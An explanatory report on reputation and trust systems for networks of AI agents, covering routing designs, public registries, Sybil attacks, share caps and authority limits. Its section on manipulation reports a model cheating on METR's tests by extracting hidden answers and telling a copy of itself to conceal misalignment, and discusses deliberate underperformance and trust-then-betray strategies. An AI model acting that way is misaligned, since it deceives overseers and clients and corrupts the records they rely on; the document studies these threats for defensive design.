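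|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRF (Lou and colleagues) | Quality of each answer | Other agents, weighted by reputation | Each new score replaces part of the old reputation | No | No |
| RAPS (Li and colleagues) | Whether a message is useful or faulty | The receiving agent, plus witnesses | A discount on all past counts | No, but credibility as a witness is separate | No |
| Blockchain design (Qi and colleagues) | Quality, speed and individual skills | Automatic measures or the client | Moving averages | Partly, through ten skill scores | No |
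| DART (Kumal and colleagues) | Success, quality, skill match, verification and lateness | GPT-4o and automatic checks | Moving average, but failures also count over the whole history | Partly, through a skill profile | No, only a switch to sabotage |
| BiRouter (Yang and colleagues) | Overall performance after a task | A language model | Each result multiplies the old score; no separate fading rule | Partly, since suitability comes from descriptions | No |

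### Mostly tests of honesty

In these experiments, reputation helps mainly by excluding saboteurs. Li and colleagues ran RAPS with and without its reputation component on MMLU's general-knowledge questions. With five honest agents, reputation raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.2%. When three of the five agents gave misleading arguments, it raised accuracy from 33.3% to 83.0%. The pattern was similar but weaker for BiRouter on school mathematics, where its reputation score added 1.8 percentage points under normal conditions and 7.6 when Yang and colleagues added as many unreliable agents as ordinary ones.

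These tests could reveal little about unequal ability. In four of the five designs, every agent ran on the same model. Lou and colleagues created "low", "medium" and "high" ability by instructing copies of DeepSeek-R1 to answer badly, passably or well. The "low" group stood for both incompetent and malicious agents, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether DRF distinguishes them. Within 30 coding tasks, the reputations of the "high" agents rose and those of the "low" agents fell. This is encouraging evidence about fixed differences in ability, but not about changes in ability.

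Qi and colleagues simulated whether each task succeeded. The probability of success depended on the agent's workload and on how many of the required skills it had, with a skill counted if the agent scored at least 0.4 on it. Raising a skill score from 0.45 to 0.95 therefore made no difference to the simulated results. The 20 agents' reputations all started at 0.5 and after 50 rounds ranged only from 0.429 to 0.558, although the task success rate had risen from 80% to 94%. A worked example in the same study gives reputations of 0.72 to 0.84 at around round 31, which is hard to reconcile with that range.

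Kumal and colleagues tested a sudden change for the worse. Three agents behaved well for the first 29 rounds and then began corrupting some or all of their work. DART took two rounds to remove the agent that corrupted all of its work, 11 to remove the one that corrupted 70%, and 20 to remove the one that corrupted 60%. It removed no honest agents. Without saboteurs, adding reputation to a system that matched tasks only by skill raised the success rate from 89.1% to 90.4%, a gain smaller than the variation between the five runs of each version.

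### Would the designs register a jump?

DART compares an agent's skill profile with a task's requirements by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions. An agent that scores 0.9 for both coding and planning gets the same match as one that scores 0.3 for both. An upgrade that improved every skill by the same proportion wouldn't change the match, even if somebody updated the profile, so the reputation score would have to reflect the whole improvement.

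That score would recover slowly because of the penalty for past failures. The agent that failed 40% of its first 200 tasks and then 5% of its next 200 would still have an overall failure rate of 22.5%. A new agent of equal ability would have a rate of about 5% and so a smaller penalty.

Even a perfect reputation would bring an agent little extra work, because DART turns scores into probabilities that stay close together. Suppose 19 agents suit a task equally well and are equally busy, and the three parts of the allocation score have equal weight. An agent with a reputation of 1 would receive 6.2% of tasks if the other 18 had reputations of 0.5, compared with 5.3% if all 19 had the same reputation. This gives newcomers plenty of chances, but it gives a much stronger agent too little weight even after the network has identified it.

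RAPS has a different problem, which is that it can penalize witnesses for honestly reporting an improvement. Before accepting a witness's report, an agent compares it with its own opinion and rejects it if the two differ by too much relative to their uncertainty. Suppose the agent remembers 35 good results out of 50 from another agent before an upgrade, and a witness reports 47 out of 50 after it. Ignoring any discounting of old evidence, the two differ by 3.2 standard deviations. If the tolerance is 3, the agent rejects the honest report and lowers the witness's credibility.

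The agent can still accept a report from a witness it already trusts. The test is useful against liars because false reports also tend to differ from what others have experienced. But it assumes that agents' abilities stay roughly constant, so an accurate report of a large jump in ability looks much like a lie. Li and colleagues could reduce this problem by having witnesses attach dates or model versions to their evidence. An agent could then try out a new report before holding it against the witness.

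### What a public registry records

An agent's reputation can carry over from one network to another only if both can identify it as the same agent. Several projects have proposed public registries for this purpose. The best known is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers published a draft in August 2025 and launched it on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. It has separate registries for agents' identities, client feedback and the results of independent checks.

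Under ERC-8004, clients post ratings with optional labels, and anyone can calculate a summary, but there is no official score. The standard's summary function requires the user to specify which clients' ratings to include, because an operator could otherwise skew the result with fake clients. Whoever reads the registry chooses whether to weight the ratings equally, use EigenTrust or apply another method. An agent could therefore have a good reputation with one network and a poor one with another, based on the same evidence.

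An agent's identity in ERC-8004 is a token that points to a description, and the owner can change the description without changing the token. If the owner replaces the agent's model, the agent keeps its old ratings. The registries in the two blockchain designs have the same weakness because neither records the model or its version. Qi and colleagues record an agent's identifier, cryptographic key, role, skills and reputation, and Kumal and colleagues record its cryptographic identity, skills and a financial deposit.

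Keeping the old record unchanged when an agent is updated is the slowest of the policies compared earlier. A blockchain can prove that nobody altered the old results, but not that they are still relevant.

### People and software agents

A person's ability usually changes gradually, so last year's work is a reasonable guide to this year's. But an operator can replace a software agent's model overnight while keeping the agent's name. DART permanently excludes agents caught sabotaging work, which may make sense when the operator is dishonest. If a faulty model caused the damage, though, the ban would also exclude any better model that replaces it.

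Copying agents should make the newcomer problem easier to solve. Pallais had to hire 952 people to create their records, and each record was useful for only one person. But results from one copy of an agent are good evidence about another copy with the same model, instructions and tools. Copies working in parallel could also complete the 20-task test in the time that one task takes. The network could give them past tasks with known results, so the test wouldn't put any customer's work at risk.

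For the same reason, a network shouldn't treat copies as independent raters. Under EigenTrust, copies could also raise one another's standing. They can gain too much influence without any bad intent, though someone deliberately using copies to gain influence is a separate danger.

In human markets, newcomers benefit from the limit on how much established people can work. The best freelance programmer has only so many hours, so some jobs go to less established people, who then build records of their own. A software agent can often run in parallel and take on every job at once. If buyers always choose the agent with the best reputation, no other agent will get the jobs that could show it is now better. A network of software agents therefore has to deliberately reserve some jobs for exploration, meaning for agents with less established reputations.

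The value of a reputation for conduct carries over well to AI agents. An operator may keep the same habits from one model to the next, including whether it announces upgrades, tests them properly and compensates clients for mistakes. A registry could record conduct for each operator and skill for each version of its agent. The operator's record would also help predict whether a new version is an improvement before it has completed any tasks. If nine of the operator's last ten upgrades improved results, the Beta formula gives an 83% chance that the next one will too.

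## Can a capable agent manipulate the record that sets its weight?

An operator's history of successful upgrades helps predict its next one only if the history is genuine. Operators that know how a network uses its records have reasons to shape them, and an agent whose training rewarded high scores may too. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) discuss three threats to reputation systems: users who start afresh after getting a bad reputation, careless or dishonest feedback, and invented feedback from fake accounts. A capable agent might also get successes on its record without doing the work, hide its ability, or build up trust in order to betray it.

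### Inflating results

METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, got inflated results when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated on some of the software tasks, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

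| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus. METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

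A router would face the same choice. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, fails 20 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the router drops those tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The agent's ability could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how many of the 30 tasks it could have solved honestly. Dropping them assumes they were no harder than the rest, but an agent has most reason to cheat on tasks it expects to fail. The network could find out more by having the agent repeat the 30 tasks under closer supervision. It should also record the cheating separately, because an agent that cheats deserves less authority even if it is very able.

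Counting detected cheating as failure doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. If an agent would solve a task honestly with probability h, and the network catches cheating with probability d, the agent does better by cheating whenever

1 − d > h

If the network catches 30% of cheating, the agent gains by cheating on any task it has less than a 70% chance of solving honestly. Suppose each detected case also removes L successes from the agent's record. Cheating then pays off only if 1 − d − dL > h, where d is the detection rate and h is the agent's chance of solving the task honestly. At 30% detection, a penalty of about 2.33 successes would eliminate the gain even on impossible tasks. The network can estimate d by giving its judge known examples of cheating and measuring the fraction it catches.

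Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. This fits the prediction that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, but one model doesn't establish a trend. METR believes prompts and task wording also affect the rate.

A low rate of detected cheating may mean that the model hides its cheating well. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, Sol tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If copies of a model check one another's work in a network, such behaviour could corrupt the records directly. OpenAI had to approve METR's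 post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Hiding ability

An agent can also gain by looking weaker than it is. Economists call one version of this problem the ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar) describes how Soviet planners gave a factory a higher target in later years if it met or exceeded its current one. The manager therefore had to weigh higher rewards for good performance now against harder targets later. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models this choice mathematically.

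*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983; published as an article in 1985) examines what happens when the planner can't commit to future terms. In the model, a factory is either productive or unproductive, and only the factory knows which. The planner offers payment terms for one year, observes the output, and then sets terms for the next. To keep an unproductive factory running, the planner must offer terms that leave a productive one with a profit. Once the planner knows that a factory is productive, it can set terms that take this profit away.

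For example, suppose a productive factory can earn $50,000 this year by producing as much as it likes, but will then earn nothing next year. If it produces only as much as an unproductive factory would, it earns $25,000 this year and, because the planner still offers the generous terms, $50,000 next year. Hiding its ability earns $75,000 in total, and honesty earns $50,000. The factory will hide its ability if it values a dollar of profit next year at more than 50 cents this year. If the planner could make a binding promise to keep the same terms for both years, the factory would have no reason to hide. Freixas and colleagues show that without such a promise, the planner may have to accept worse terms in the first year to get the factory to reveal its productivity.

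A router that ranks agents by raw success rate creates a similar incentive. In the earlier example of unequal case mix, the strong agent solved 60% of hard tasks and 99% of easy ones, while the weak agent solved 20% and 90%. If the strong agent shows its ability, the router sends it hard tasks and its success rate falls to 60%. If it deliberately fails one in eleven of the easy tasks it could solve, it looks just like the weak agent and keeps a 90% success rate. When the router then gives more work to agents with higher success rates, the strong agent gets more work by understating its ability, as Rory suggested an agent might.

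The table compares the two strategies over 100 tasks. Ability is on the Rasch scale. Easy tasks are set at difficulty 0 and hard tasks at 3.6, the gap implied by the weak agent's results.

| Strong agent's strategy | Success rate | Estimated ability after adjusting for difficulty | Income at $1 per success | Income if hard successes pay $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show ability and get hard tasks | 60% | 4.0 | $60 | $180 |
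| Hide ability and keep easy tasks | 90% | 2.2 | $90 | $90 |

Besides adjusting for difficulty, which reverses the ranking, the network can reverse the financial incentive by paying more for hard tasks. The strong agent succeeds at 60% of hard tasks and 90% of easy ones, so it prefers hard tasks if they pay more than 1.5 times as much. The weak agent prefers easy tasks unless hard ones pay more than 4.5 times as much. At any ratio between 1.5 and 4.5, the strong agent chooses hard tasks and the weak agent chooses easy ones, so nobody has to identify the stronger agent in advance. If hard tasks also cost more to attempt, the ratio has to be higher.

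The network must not lower the price of hard tasks once the strong agent starts solving them, or it will bring the ratchet effect back. Software could lower the price by accident if it re-estimates difficulty from recent results, since a strong agent's successes would make its own tasks look easier. The network could avoid this by estimating difficulty from other agents' results or by fixing prices for a set period.

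Competition can also weaken an agent's incentive to hide its ability. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labour-market competition and almost none with it. This held whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. An agent that can move to another network has less reason to fear that its current one will exploit its ability.

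In controlled tests, some language models have deliberately underperformed when told to, or when they learned that a high score would have consequences they were trying to avoid. The prediction that agents will do this to influence a router is still unconfirmed. More capable agents should find it easier, because they have more ability to hide and should be better at judging how a weaker agent would perform. METR found that Sol reasoned about its test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, which concealment would probably require.

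Tests alone don't solve the problem. An agent that passes honestly has shown that it is capable, but one that fails may have failed on purpose. To find strong agents, a network therefore has to make passing worthwhile, for example by giving agents that pass access to better-paid work.

### Spending a good name

An agent can behave well on small tasks until the network trusts it with a large one, and then betray that trust. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* calls building a reputation and then exploiting it "oscillation" in its 2026 list of threats. Whether the agent benefits from betrayal depends on what it would lose.

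Suppose an agent earns v from each honest task and has a probability α of leaving the network after each one for unrelated reasons. Its expected future earnings are

v(1 − α) + v(1 − α)² + v(1 − α)³ + … = v(1 − α)/α

Here 1 − α discounts future work, much as it does in Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a study of reputation among people who can easily change their names. If betrayal brings a one-time gain of G and the network always detects it and expels the agent, betrayal pays when

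G > v(1 − α)/α

If an agent earns $2 per task and has a 1% chance of leaving after each, its future work is worth $198. It therefore has a financial reason to steal $5,000 but not a $40 refund. It would have to expect about 2,500 more tasks for honesty to be the better choice when $5,000 is at stake. If the network detects only half of betrayals, the agent's expected loss from stealing is halved.

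A long record of small tasks is weak evidence about large ones because an honest agent and a patient dishonest one would produce the same record. Suppose 5% of agents are waiting for a chance to steal. An agent that completes 1,000 small tasks without a failure still has a 5% chance of being one of them. A formula that only counts successes would put its failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. On a $5,000 job, that rate implies an expected loss of at most about $15, so a $50 check would not seem worth paying for. But a 5% chance of theft makes the expected loss $250, which easily justifies the check.

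Trust can also spread from one kind of task to another without good reason. Networks often have few results for each agent on each skill, so they may borrow evidence from related skills. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied estimates of the form

estimated ability = Σ(w × n × s) / Σ(w × n)

where n is the number of results on each skill, s is the success rate on it, and w is how relevant it is to the new task. If an agent has results on only one related skill, w and n cancel out and the estimate is simply s. A perfect score on a single cheap task would therefore give the agent an estimated ability of 100% on a valuable task that it had never attempted.

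In one of Xia and Wang's pools, an agent with this kind of record drew tasks away from better agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shortfall in ability compared with using the best agent for each skill rose from 0 to 0.94. Verifying the record wouldn't have helped, because it was genuine. Reducing w wouldn't have helped either, because w cancels out. Xia and Wang limited the damage by not borrowing evidence for an agent with no results on the skill in question, though an attacker could still get around this rule with extra effort.

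Giving every agent two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures, as the tutorial's sampler did, would stop the terms from cancelling. With w = 0.1, one perfect result on a related skill would then give an estimate of only 51%. But 1,000 such results would still give 98%, so the network would also need to cap the total evidence it borrows from related skills. These limits would disadvantage an honest agent that improves across the board, because it would have to prove itself again on each skill.

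Detecting betrayal afterwards helps only if the agent plans to betray repeatedly. In Kumal and colleagues' simulation, DART took 2 to 20 rounds to remove agents that suddenly began sabotaging work, which would be too late to stop a single large theft. A network can instead require a bond, a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. For the agent whose future work is worth $198, a bond of about $4,800 would remove the gain from stealing $5,000.

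A network can also check valuable jobs even when the agent has a good record. The designers of ERC-8004 intended this, with stronger validation for higher-stakes tasks. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed deployment of the standard's registry for such checks on any main network by 13 May 2026.

An operator has the strongest incentive to cheat on an agent's last job before retiring it, because there will be no future work under that name to lose. Friedman and Resnick cite research by the economist Steven Tadelis in which being able to sell a good name preserves the incentive to protect it until the end. Operators could sell ERC-8004 identities, which are transferable, but a buyer may want the name only to exploit it. A network should therefore not assume that a good record still applies after the identity changes owners.

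A more capable agent has more to lose from betrayal. If it earns $4 per task instead of $2, its future work is worth $396. But the network is also likely to assign it larger jobs, and the risk of betrayal grows if the value of those jobs rises faster than the agent's ordinary earnings. So far, the evidence about AI agents comes from simulations, and the condition for betrayal comes from theory.

### Discarding a bad name

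An agent loses little from being expelled if it can return under a new name. In the example above, an agent that returned to full earnings after 20 unpaid tasks under its new name would lose $40 by betraying the network, not $198. People have been changing names in this way for decades. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who joined a series of online support groups, claiming illnesses she had invented, and moved on each time the members found out.

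Friedman and Resnick modelled a large population of players who meet in random pairs. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who cheats, as long as names are permanent. This arrangement collapses if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat in every round and return as a newcomer each time.

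Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players. Starting again then costs more than cheating gains. But honest newcomers pay too, and the average value per round falls from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

where α is the share of players who leave each round. If the average player stays for 10 rounds, the loss is 5.3%. If players stay for 100 rounds, it is 0.5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Frequent replacement of agents would therefore make the problem worse if each new version had to start with a new name.

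The loss from distrusting newcomers could be larger when agents differ in ability. In Friedman and Resnick's model, reputation gives agents a reason to behave well but doesn't indicate skill, so distrusting a newcomer wastes no special talent. But if an honest newcomer solves 95% of tasks and the established agents solve 80%, the network has 15 more failures for every 100 tasks it gives to them instead of the newcomer.

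Entry fees can replace dues, but a single fee may not suit everyone. In another of their examples, a lifetime in the game is worth 10 points, and wealthy players feel only 1% of any fee. Cheating once gains 1 point, so only a fee of over 100 would deter a wealthy player from cheating and returning. Poorer players, who feel the full cost, wouldn't join if the fee were more than 10. A capable agent with high earnings resembles the wealthy player, so a fee large enough to deter it could shut out honest agents that earn less.

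Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity, but encryption prevents it from learning which identifier the applicant received. In the model, this restores full cooperation without making people reveal who they are to the community. For AI agents, the operator would be the natural holder of the identifier.

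### Posing as many agents

One operator can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In the earlier group of eleven, six agents that were right 70% of the time had enough combined weight to outvote the one that was right 99% of the time. An operator with six accounts for the same 70% agent could therefore overrule the strong agent, even though each account had earned its record honestly. The network should count the accounts as one bloc, but that requires a way to identify which accounts belong together.

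*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that a network without a central authority to verify identities can't reliably prevent one participant from posing as many under realistic conditions. If the network requires each identity to solve a computational puzzle, the weakest honest participants must be able to solve it, so someone with 50 times their computing resources can support at least 50 identities. If the network doesn't test all identities at the same time, an attacker can create any number by reusing the same computer. Douceur's result concerns resources, not intelligence, but a test based on difficult work would similarly let a more capable agent pass as more participants, and making the test harder would exclude the weakest honest ones.

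Checking credentials doesn't solve this either if the attacker can obtain genuine ones. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for identifying AI agents, lists a swarm of individually valid identities as one threat.

Reputation formulas have a related weakness. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation system can be immune to Sybil attacks, in which an attacker creates fake identities. Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if renaming the participants doesn't change their scores. Suppose an attacker creates a fake counterpart for every real participant and copies all the ratings between them. The two groups are identical except for their names, so a symmetric formula must give the highest-ranked fake the same score as the highest-ranked real agent. According to Xia and Wang, formulas like the one Google used to rank web pages are symmetric. EigenTrust is asymmetric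 only when its designers choose some agents to trust in advance.

Attacks on agent reputations are already common, as Xiong and colleagues found when they examined over 150,000 ratings on three blockchains that host ERC-8004.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose displayed scores these reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
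| Rated agents with no valid ratings after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of creating or destroying a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

ERC-8004 stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but the rule applies to account addresses, and one person can control several. Most ratings also had no link to a verifiable transaction. At these prices, an attacker doesn't need a capable agent or much money. The figures depend on how the researchers flagged coordinated accounts, and they don't show that the agents themselves planned any of the activity.

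*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only around 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't always an attack, and some of those people may have had ordinary reasons for it. But counting each agent that supports a claim as an independent opinion would still be badly wrong.

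More capable agents might make fake identities harder to detect by giving each one a convincing history and style, though this is a prediction. They might also need fewer fake identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by Cui and Du on debates in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents, and those agents used confident reasoning to draw the others towards the attacker's chosen answer.

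### What the defences cost honest newcomers

One defence is to calculate reputation separately for each buyer, starting with the sellers that buyer already trusts. Trust then flows along records of payment, and no link can carry more than its capacity. If genuine participants have paid a group of fake identities only $5 in total, the group can receive at most $5 worth of trust, however many identities it contains.

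*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested three formulas based on payment links, using 157 days of records from 16 blockchains. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending, making it about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends sellers used by similar buyers. However, the full dataset contains 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million, or about 9 cents each. When payments are this small, a cost of 20% of spending may not deter an attacker who expects to profit from one large job.

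This protection also holds back newcomers. An excellent agent with no paying customers has no payment links, so a formula that relies on them gives it no reputation. Filtering out suspicious ratings has a similar effect. On Base, removing them left nearly seven in eight rated agents without valid ratings, and no one could tell from the remaining records which of those agents were good. A defence against over-weighting dishonest agents can therefore severely under-weight honest ones.

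Direct tests let a capable newcomer prove its skill without waiting for customers, but they are also weaker when new identities are easy to create. In the earlier 20-task test, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time has only a 0.4% chance of passing. But if its operator entered it under 200 names, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass.

Charging for each attempt would make this expensive with little effect on good agents. At $10 per test, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would spend about $11 on average to pass, while the 60% agent would spend about $2,800. The fee could stay low enough for most honest newcomers to afford. Passing wouldn't show how an agent would behave when it could gain by cheating, so the network would still need to check its valuable jobs or require a bond.

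## How much influence should a network let one agent accumulate?

Suppose the defences have worked and the network's ranking is right. The best agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, the next best on 80%, and both are honest. If the only aim is to complete each task as it arrives, the router should always choose the best agent, which will end up doing nearly all the work. The network then gathers little evidence about the others, a single fault in that agent can affect everything, and the agent's own output may start to shape what counts as success.

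### How a small lead grows

One agent can accumulate influence without anyone choosing it, because each success brings the agent more work and so more chances to succeed. Suppose a router starts each agent with one point, adds a point for every success, and assigns tasks in proportion to points. Agents A and B are equally good, but A happens to get the first three successes. A then has four points and B has one, so A has an 80% chance of getting the next task.

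| Stage | A's points | B's points | A's chance of getting the next task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After the first success | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| After the second | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| After the third | 4 | 1 | 80% |

Such a run is common, since the first three successes go to the same agent half the time. From this position, A's long-run share will average 80%, with about a one in three chance of exceeding 90%. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. When two equally capable agents start with equal weight, every final division of the work is equally likely, so half the time one agent gets more than three quarters of the tasks.

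A router that favours leaders more strongly entrenches them sooner. If it assigned tasks in proportion to the square of each agent's points, whichever agent succeeded first would be four times as likely as the other to get the next task. The other agent would have a 54% chance of never recording a success.

Now suppose A succeeds 95% of the time and B 80%. Under the original rule, A's share will eventually approach 100%, but luck can keep B ahead for a long time. In about a quarter of runs, B still has more points after 1,000 tasks. In about a fifth of runs, B gets the first three successes. If we then replace individual results with their averages, A needs roughly 15,000 tasks to catch up.

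An agent's total successes are misleading because they partly reflect how many tasks the router gave it. Success rates on randomly assigned tasks distinguish a real advantage from a lucky one much faster. After each agent had done 100 such tasks, A would have the higher rate more than 99.9% of the time. If the agents were equally good, A's lead in points would not help it in this comparison.

An agent can also gain work for reasons unrelated to its results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems may prefer to deal with other AI systems instead of people, either because those systems are fast, cheap or compatible, or because of bias. This could give some systems a more central role than anyone intended.

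### When one agent does nearly everything

If the leader gets every task, the network gets no new results from the other agents and can miss an improvement in any of them. Exploration solves this with a fairly small drop in performance. Giving 5% of tasks to the 80% agent lowers the network's success rate by 0.75 percentage points. The need to keep learning therefore justifies reserving a small share of tasks for the other agents, but not splitting tasks equally.

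In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out that people who step in only for rare emergencies lose the routine experience they need to handle them. They suggest keeping people in practice by occasionally giving them tasks that the system would otherwise give to AI.

Concentration also increases the damage a single fault can do. Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance per day of a fault that ruins all its work, and the network handles 1,000 tasks a day. If the leader does all the work, the network has a 1% chance of losing all 1,000 tasks that day. If two agents split the work evenly, the chance of losing all 1,000 falls to 0.01%, but there is a 1.98% chance of losing 500. The average loss is ten tasks a day either way. Splitting the work reduces the harm from faults only if losing 1,000 tasks is more than twice as bad as losing 500. That could be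 true of a company whose staff could take over 500 tasks in a day but not 1,000.

Splitting work among copies of one model can help if a server fails, but it doesn't protect against a fault in the model itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that many agents will run on a few similar models and so share security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses.

Errors can also accumulate when one task's output becomes the next task's input. In a small experiment in the same report, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model used the new version to answer factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Only one model did the rewriting, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of models would have preserved more facts.

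The leader's work may also influence the judge. Suppose the judge compares new answers with stored examples of good work, most of which the leader wrote. The leader and a rival are each right 90% of the time, and the judge rejects every wrong answer. It accepts 95% of right answers in the leader's familiar style but only 75% in the rival's. The leader's recorded success rate will be 85.5% and the rival's 67.5%, although they are equally accurate. The leader will then get more work and supply even more of the examples.

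Voting on what counts as success could have the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that several agents could assess a result and be rewarded for agreeing with the majority. If most of the assessors run the leader's model, this would reward agreement with the leader. To guard against this, the network could keep a set of tests and examples that the leader didn't help produce.

### What a share cap costs

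Capping the leader's share costs the fraction of tasks moved multiplied by the gap in success rates. If the 95% agent may do only half the work and the 80% agent does the rest, the network's success rate is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

The cap lowers the success rate by 7.5 percentage points, raising failures from 50 to 125 per thousand tasks. A cap of 90% would lower the success rate by only 1.5 points.

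A cap on an agent's share of the work may not prevent enough harm to justify the extra failures it causes. With the daily faults described above, capping the leader at half the work lowers the chance of a total failure from 1% to 0.01%, but it causes 75 extra failures every ordinary day. The cap is worthwhile only if a total failure does damage equivalent to about 7,600 failed tasks, beyond the tasks lost that day. A payment system might meet that condition, but few support desks would.

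If a fault is obvious, the network can get most of a cap's protection, and give up less, by keeping a rival agent ready to take over. A ready rival helps less when nobody notices the fault, as with subtly wrong advice. A cap would limit how many customers received that advice before someone found the problem.

A cap also lowers the success rate less if the router chooses carefully which tasks to move. In the earlier example of unequal case mix, the strong agent succeeded on 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and the weak agent on 90% and 20%. If half the tasks are easy, giving all of those to the weak agent lowers the overall success rate by 4.5 percentage points compared with using the strong agent for everything. Giving it a random half of all tasks lowers the rate by 12.25 points. Moving only easy tasks still requires some exploration on hard ones.

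The cap must apply to the combined influence of all agents with the same underlying model or owner. Otherwise, an operator whose agent reaches the limit could get around it by registering another copy.

### Authority as a separate decision

A network can lose much less by limiting what its leading agent may do without a check than by limiting how much work that agent gets. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman distinguished three reasons to consider someone trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular area, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, and integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts. Ability doesn't guarantee the other two, so an excellent accountant may still embezzle. For an AI agent, the practical question is whether it follows its operator's intentions and respects its limits when nobody is checking.

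A record of successes is mainly evidence of ability. Suppose a wrongful account deletion costs $5,000, and an upgrade reduces J's rate of mistaken deletions from 5% to 1%. The expected loss from mistakes falls from $250 to $50 per deletion. A 1% chance that J will misuse its permission would add another $50, which greater skill would not reduce. The new model also has no record of conduct, so the chance of misuse may be harder to estimate than before the upgrade.

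The network can calculate how much supervised experience an agent needs before it may act alone. After n actions without an error, the highest error rate consistent with the evidence is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A human check is then no longer worth paying for once

n > 3 × cost of an error / cost of a check

For a $40 refund and a $3 check, that takes 40 supervised refunds without an error. For a $5,000 deletion and a $50 check, it takes 300 supervised deletions without an error. When an operator replaces the agent's model, the count should start again, but the router can still raise the agent's share of the work as soon as tests show that the new model is better. The formula covers honest mistakes but doesn't account for planned betrayal.

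An agent can also contribute its knowledge without having the power to act on it. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) recommends separating knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposal from approval. For example, J could propose a list of accounts to delete, and a simple program without J's ability could confirm that each owner had requested deletion. Separating proposal from approval is harder when approval requires expert judgement that a weaker checker lacks.

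Putting the best agent in charge may also discourage others from correcting it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an "authority gradient" from aviation, where large differences in experience and rank can stop junior crew from raising concerns. They suggest AI agents may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because models tend to be agreeable and follow instructions.

### Who would set the limits, and on what evidence?

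*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on how much power agents can gain in a market. It covers groups as well as individual agents, because artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task people routinely do) might first emerge from many specialised agents working together. Automatic monitors would look for warning signs, such as one group monopolising computing resources or a sudden rise in success rates on test tasks. The market could respond by charging more for transactions, restricting resources, quarantining agents or, in an emergency, pausing all non-essential activity. Independent human overseers could investigate and intervene, and regulators could tax excessive accumulation of computing power.

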